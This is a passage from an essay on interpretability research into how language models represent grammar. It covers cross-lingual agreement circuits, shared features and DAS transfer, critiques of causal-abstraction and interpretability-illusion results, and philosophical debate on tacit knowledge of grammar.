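English and Spanish are related, though, and both mark number on verbs. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* covers 29 languages in five model families. In four of the languages, including Chinese and Swedish, the tested verb forms don't change with the subject. The prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", which is closer to a grammar exercise than to ordinary text. The paper compares maps of important attention heads, made by patching every head. The maps for languages that conjugate were much more similar to one another than to the maps for languages that don't.

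English, which changes the verb only after "he", "she" or "it", falls in between. Its map was closer to those of the conjugating languages when the third person singular was involved. The researchers take this to mean that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. The result probably also reflects the fact that when English has the same verb form for both subjects, as in "I speak" and "you speak", the patch has no difference in verb form to restore. The map then contains less signal and will match other maps less well whatever the model does.

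The heads that two languages shared also attended to similar parts of the prompt, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But each head's profile consists of only three numbers, the shares of attention that go to the pronoun, the verb and everything else. The average profiles of conjugating and non-conjugating languages already have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a high score doesn't show much about what a head does. The share that goes to the pronoun is more informative, at 29% in conjugating languages and 18% in the others.

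Kryvosheieva and colleagues covered the most languages. They selected units in Gemma 3 for subject-verb number agreement in each of 90 languages. The overlap between two languages' units ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax tended to overlap more (rank correlation 0.46). Similar languages also tend to share vocabulary and spelling, which could explain part of this correlation.

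### Shared features for number, gender and tense

A model could have separate agreement neurons for each language and still represent grammatical number, which agreement uses, in a common form. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such common representations in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. For each language, they trained probes to detect concepts such as plural number or past tense, then found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe.

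For some concepts, the features overlapped by up to 50%, or about 21 features in common between two sets of 32. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training text to develop features that work across languages. Removing the most widely shared quarter of the features lowered the accuracy of Llama's probes to 64%, almost as far as removing all the shared features (61%).

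These interventions changed only the probes' answers, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tried to change the model's translations. They picked one shared feature per concept by hand and set it to several times its normal maximum while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a translation from past to present or from masculine to feminine, and rarely affected the other concepts. For some concepts, a single feature was often not enough, and some edits produced nonsense such as endless repetition. Features with a large effect on a probe also didn't always have a large effect on what the model wrote. The shared features can be decoded in many languages, but the evidence that the model uses them covers only a few concepts and four languages.

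### Moving a direction from one language to another

The most systematic transfer experiment is the 2026 study of fifteen languages by Boguraev and colleagues. They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction from sentences in one language, and then swapped activations along that direction in another. They tested four multilingual models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters on three constructions, though not every language has all three:

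| Construction | English example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet [is / are] | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because [he / she] | 13 |
| Filler-gap dependency | I know that / what she saw [the / .] | 7 |

In all four models and at every position, a direction learned in one language changed predictions in other languages significantly more than it did in two controls. One control was a different construction. The other used the same sentences but replaced the real answers with random labels, such as "dog" and "run". If a direction works in Italian but fails on the random labels, that is some evidence that it represents number.

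The sentences, however, are matched almost word for word across languages, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and its Italian counterpart, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola è". A direction learned from "is" and "are" might therefore represent only the meanings of those two words, which the model links to "è" and "sono" as a dictionary would. Swapping along it would then change the Italian verb even if the model had no shared representation of grammatical number. Boguraev and colleagues raise this translation hypothesis and offer two arguments against it.

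The first is their test with new labels, such as "has" and "have" in place of "is" and "are". A link between "are" and its translations would not carry over to the new labels. For subject-verb agreement, the directions still transferred across languages significantly better than both controls. For filler-gap dependencies, where a comma replaced the full stop, transfer was greater than for random labels in every comparison, but most of the differences were not significant. They attribute the lack of significance to the small number of languages and how they scaled the scores. The test is impossible for pronoun gender because no other pair of pronouns works in all the languages.

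The second argument is that transfer depends on how similar the languages are. Boguraev and colleagues compared the odds score of each transfer with the typological distance between the two languages, a measure based on properties such as word order. In all three constructions, the odds score fell by 0.3 to 1.0 for each standard deviation of added distance. They argue that transfer would not follow grammatical similarity in this way if the direction only linked translations.

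The second argument is weaker than the first. Typological distance in their data correlates strongly with the share of related words and with token overlap. A dictionary-like link could also be stronger between Spanish and Portuguese, where many words look alike, than between Spanish and Farsi. Their data don't separate these factors. But directions also transfer between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. The evidence favours a shared grammatical variable for number agreement, but the translation hypothesis remains open for pronoun gender.

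Family membership alone explained transfer less well than typological distance did, and transfer within a family was significantly better than transfer in general at only some positions. The languages with the most training text were not clearly the best sources, although the 2025 study of English had linked a construction's frequency to how widely its direction transferred. Languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well, with a correlation of 0.70 for number agreement. These languages tended to be the ones grammatically closest to the rest, but the pattern is tentative because there were only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

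Successful transfer also doesn't mean that the languages have the same number system. Arabic has singular and plural forms, but also a dual form for exactly two things. A direction learned from English could separate one from many without representing the dual, and Boguraev and colleagues note that their method wouldn't reveal how the model encodes it.

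## How an analysis can supply the structure it reports

Boguraev and colleagues had to search for a direction that worked before they could transfer it from one language to another. Such a search tries many candidates and keeps whatever produces the predicted output. With enough freedom, it will succeed even on a network that contains nothing like the hypothesized construct. Control tasks for probes and random labels for learned directions measure this freedom in particular cases, and theoretical work has examined how far it extends in general.

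### Matching any network to any algorithm

A variable such as whether the subject is singular or plural rarely has neurons of its own, so researchers first transform a layer's activations with an *alignment map*, a reversible function that outputs as many values as it takes in. They swap one or more of the new values between two runs, then apply the function in reverse to get activations again. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the map is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves a task can be matched to every network that solves it.

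The idea of the proof is easiest to see with agreement. Different sentences leave different activations in the network, so the map can work like a lookup table:

| Sentence beginning | New number 1 | All the other new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | singular | "sentence 1" |
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | "sentence 2" |

Replacing the first sentence's first number with the second sentence's gives "plural, sentence 1". No real sentence produces this combination, so the map can pair it with any unused activation, including one that makes the network output "are". If the map treats every such combination this way, every swap succeeds, regardless of how the network computes agreement. Even an algorithm with a contrived variable would pass. For example, it could store whether the subject either is plural or begins with a vowel, but not both, and later check the first letter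 again to recover whether the subject is plural.

The full proof builds the map layer by layer for algorithms with several variables. It requires that the network solve the task, that the possible inputs be countable, as strings of words are, and that distinct inputs have distinct activations. Every output must also be reachable from every layer, and each layer must have at least one spare number to carry forward what later variables need.

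The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task. Yet the map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million parameters up. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since an untrained model doesn't solve the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model begins to learn the task only around step 3,000.

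The maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data but failed on new names. DAS failed similarly on new filler-gap vocabulary. Testing on held-out sentences from the same collection is therefore a weak safeguard, and testing on words absent from training is a much better one.

### The price of a restriction

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the lookup table, because a rotation moves all activations in the same way and can't treat each sentence separately. The search can then fail, so a match is informative again. In the experiment with names, a rotation came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its success roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

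The restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. If a network stored the subject's number in a curved arrangement, DAS would miss it, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has no such variable. There is reason to doubt this assumption for syntax in particular. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Jennifer White and colleagues found that a non-linear structural probe recovered syntax better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

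Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable because they follow the model's abilities, but say they can't justify this intuition formally. They also note that a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the rotation may have learned part of the task. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists partial remedies, such as giving each variable a separate part of the network and changing several variables at once. These make it harder, but not impossible, for a contrived map to pass.

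### A swap that opens a new pathway

Even a swap along one straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network that copies its input, a single number x. Its three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*.

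Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, stores the input, and swaps along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

- base activations: (1, 0, 1), output 1
- source activations: (5, 0, 5), output 5
- difference along the direction: (5 − 1)/√2 = 2.83
- edited activations: (1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1)
- output: 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

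The output is exactly what the hypothesis predicts, although the third unit still holds the base value, 1. The edit took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and wrote part of it into the second, which is always inactive when the network runs without the edit.

This can easily happen in a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gave something to the other, so the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small picks "Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use the signal. Although the MLPs in between contribute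 little, Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to the MLP of layer 8 as well as to the residual stream there. The middle column shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
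| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. Leaving out the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check. The number direction in pythia-1b's main agreement head in effect passed it too, since swapping that direction alone shifted the choice of verb about as much as swapping the head's whole output.

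In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, disputed the word "illusion". They applied the check to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check rejects the correct direction.

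That figure depends on the length of the remainder. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as one normally would for a swap along a direction, gives an output of 5, and the third unit passes. But the suspect direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because removing the ineffective part always leaves the same line in this network, and swapping along that line transfers the whole output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating its hidden layer would exchange the two directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate components.

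Wu and colleagues also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they see a swap that changes the answer 4.2% of the time as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half matters. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the source's answer.

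The two groups agree on most of the facts. Both find that the residual stream after layer 8 encodes the name's position, and that the MLP encodes hardly any of this information. Wu and colleagues regard a pathway that becomes active under an edit as a real property of the network, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn how to control the network. But a pathway that is inactive on all ordinary sentences can't support the claim that the network uses a grammatical construct, because that claim is about how it processes them.

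### When gender controls the verb

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, produced a similar effect with a rule that no speaker of English follows. They include Yao and Boguraev, who worked on the agreement circuit and the shared filler-gap directions. They paired sentences so that the subject's gender determined the number of the verb:

- The man next to the counter → is
- The woman next to the counter → are

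Pythia-1b doesn't behave this way, but a map trained on such pairs made gender control the verb in new test sentences. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two of the resulting numbers. A rotation alone had a weaker but nonzero effect.

The map links two directions that the model uses for separate purposes. Activations for "man" and "woman" differ along one, and moving along the other makes plural verbs more likely. Once the two are linked, swapping in the value for "woman" also pushes the activation towards "are". This can happen even when neither direction is dormant or ineffective, so the check that Makelov and colleagues used could miss it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates two classes of input cleanly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter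 conditions.

To detect such *parasite features*, they moved activations to many points in the plane of the two adjusted numbers and recorded which verb the model produced. With the gender rule, the activations for men and women were separated along one diagonal, but the verb changed along the other. When they trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, the activations for sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

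The same test cast doubt on a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B uses a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. Swaps along the learned direction changed the tens digit as predicted, but when the researchers deleted the plane, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, though deleting a variable that the model depends on should usually reduce accuracy more.

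### What the test sentences decide in advance

The link between "woman" and "are" came from the sentences, and the training procedure returned it as a feature. Ordinary agreement templates can also supply part of a result, though less obviously. *CausalGym*, for example, fills the slots of a sentence frame to generate pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) labels the slots in a standard set of agreement templates, such as the one for "The customer that hates the dancer laughs". N1 always marks the subject, and N2 marks the other noun.

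Suppose a researcher fills the frame "The N1 near the N2", learns a direction at the second word, and finds that swapping along it changes "is" to "are". The direction could be described as storing the number of the subject, but "marks a plural noun" fits just as well, because the subject is always the second word and the researcher chose that position knowing this. The word "subject" in the first description comes from the frame, and the experiment doesn't test how the model finds the subject, which is the hard part of agreement.

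Testing a noun that is in the same position but isn't the subject would help separate the two descriptions. In "The guard's key", the second word is a possessor, and the verb agrees with "key". If the direction only marks plural nouns, swapping in the plural value at "guard" should leave the model's prediction as "is", just as the model should predict "is" after "The guards' key". If the direction stores the number of the subject, the swap should change the prediction to "are".

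Yao and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that the model reads as single tokens, which makes positions easy to line up but excludes many rarer words. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that agreement accuracy depends on the particular nouns and verbs, with error rates above 30% for infrequent verbs in nonsense sentences. A template filled with common words therefore tests agreement where models are most accurate. Some templates also produce fewer distinct tests than they seem to. *Attribution Analysis* found sentences in the original set that were identical up to and including the verb, so the same test counted more than once.

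The direct remedy is to test on sentences outside the template. Yao and colleagues added an adverb to their original template, and only then discovered that their circuit fails after one.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders don't need templates or grammatical labels, but their features can be easy to interpret even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights.

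To score a feature, a large language model wrote an explanation of it from texts in which it was active, then used the explanation to try to tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones. In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores, while in the 70-million-parameter model the random versions scored lower. As a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, and the scores fell to about chance. The features therefore depend on the text having consistent words but, in the larger models, not on training.

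The features themselves did differ. In random networks, most responded to one word or a few, at every layer. In trained networks, features in higher layers responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and that a random network largely preserves it. They tried this idea in small artificial networks but leave the cause open.

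A feature that responds to "the" is little evidence of grammar, however clearly it can be described. If a feature responds to subjects regardless of the noun, that is better evidence that training produced it. In their studies of agreement and ambiguity, Marks, Hanna and their colleagues went beyond interpretability scores by changing the features and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. An autoencoder trained on the same model with random weights would still be a useful baseline. If it also yielded features that people label "plural subject", the label would reflect how people interpret features more than what the model learned.

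### How often studies find what they look for

Graichen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that analyses often succeed regardless of what the model can do. Of the 147 studies in their review that used probes, 85% reported recovering the syntactic information they tested for, with no substantial differences between phenomena. The models' grammatical judgements varied much more, with median accuracy on BLiMP above 85% for all kinds of agreement but below 75% for islands, binding, quantifiers and negative polarity items. If probing success reflected how well models handle a construct, one would expect probes to fail more often where judgements are poor.

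Part of the mismatch may come from how Graichen and colleagues classified the studies. They recorded whether each one recovered the information, failed or had mixed results, so a probe that barely works can count the same as a nearly perfect one. Models may also encode information that they use badly. And studies that find nothing are harder to publish, which would raise the success rate for every phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues take this bias into account and still conclude that transformers encode a substantial amount of syntax. That seems right for syntax in general. But if probes succeed about equally often whichever construct they test for, a probe's success is weak evidence that a model encodes a particular construct.

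This problem also affects studies of models' internal mechanisms. Of the 140 such papers, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, and the result again varied little across phenomena. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of languages and models. English was the only language in 69% of the papers, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review, so many of the studies that confirm one another examined nearly the same model.

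### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Philosophers faced a similar problem about human speakers decades earlier. Two grammars can have different rules and still produce the same sentences. In 1970, W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that merely fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. He doubted that it makes sense to say speakers unconsciously follow one of these grammars and not the other, since everything they say fits both.

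In 1981 Gareth Evans described a tiny language whose ten names and ten predicates combine into a hundred sentences. One theory of this language has a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21 rules, one for each name, one for each predicate and one for combining them. Both assign the same meanings. Evans held that speakers tacitly know the shorter theory if a single state explains their understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. This leads to two testable predictions. Speakers who learn a new name from a few sentences should at once understand it in the others, and speakers who lose a name through brain damage should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

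In the 1980s, Martin Davies developed the idea into a general requirement that the causal structure inside the speaker mirror the structure of the theory. Where the theory derives many results from one rule, a single causal factor in the speaker should account for them.

Some experiments on language models come close to Evans's tests. Removing one unit from Lakretz's LSTM damaged agreement with plural subjects in several kinds of sentence, as we would expect if a single state were responsible for agreement in all of them. In a version of the learning test, Howitt and colleagues trained a network on more clefts, but its handling of topicalization didn't improve. Pythia-1b mirrors the grammar imperfectly, because the grammar has one agreement rule and the model seems to use different neurons after an adverb.

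Critics have asked what such a match would establish. Crispin Wright questioned what is gained by describing the common cause as knowledge of a rule, when the causal explanation seems to work without that description. Evans accepted that these states are not ordinary beliefs, since speakers can't use them to reason about other things. Michael Devitt argued in 2006 that a grammar is a theory of sentences, not of minds, and that speakers can process language in a way that respects its rules without representing them. On this view, a network could make verbs agree with their subjects perfectly without representing subjects, and the grammar would be just as true of English.

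The proof by Sutter and colleagues is a bigger problem for Davies's demand than for Evans's tests. If any reversible map may decide what counts as a single causal factor, then every network that gets the sentences right mirrors every grammar that does, and Quine's doubt applies again. Evans's tests, which use damage and new learning, don't need such a map. Their results can still be misleading, because a damaged network may compensate and a few hundred new examples may be too few to teach it anything, but these are ordinary experimental problems that a larger or better-controlled study can reduce.
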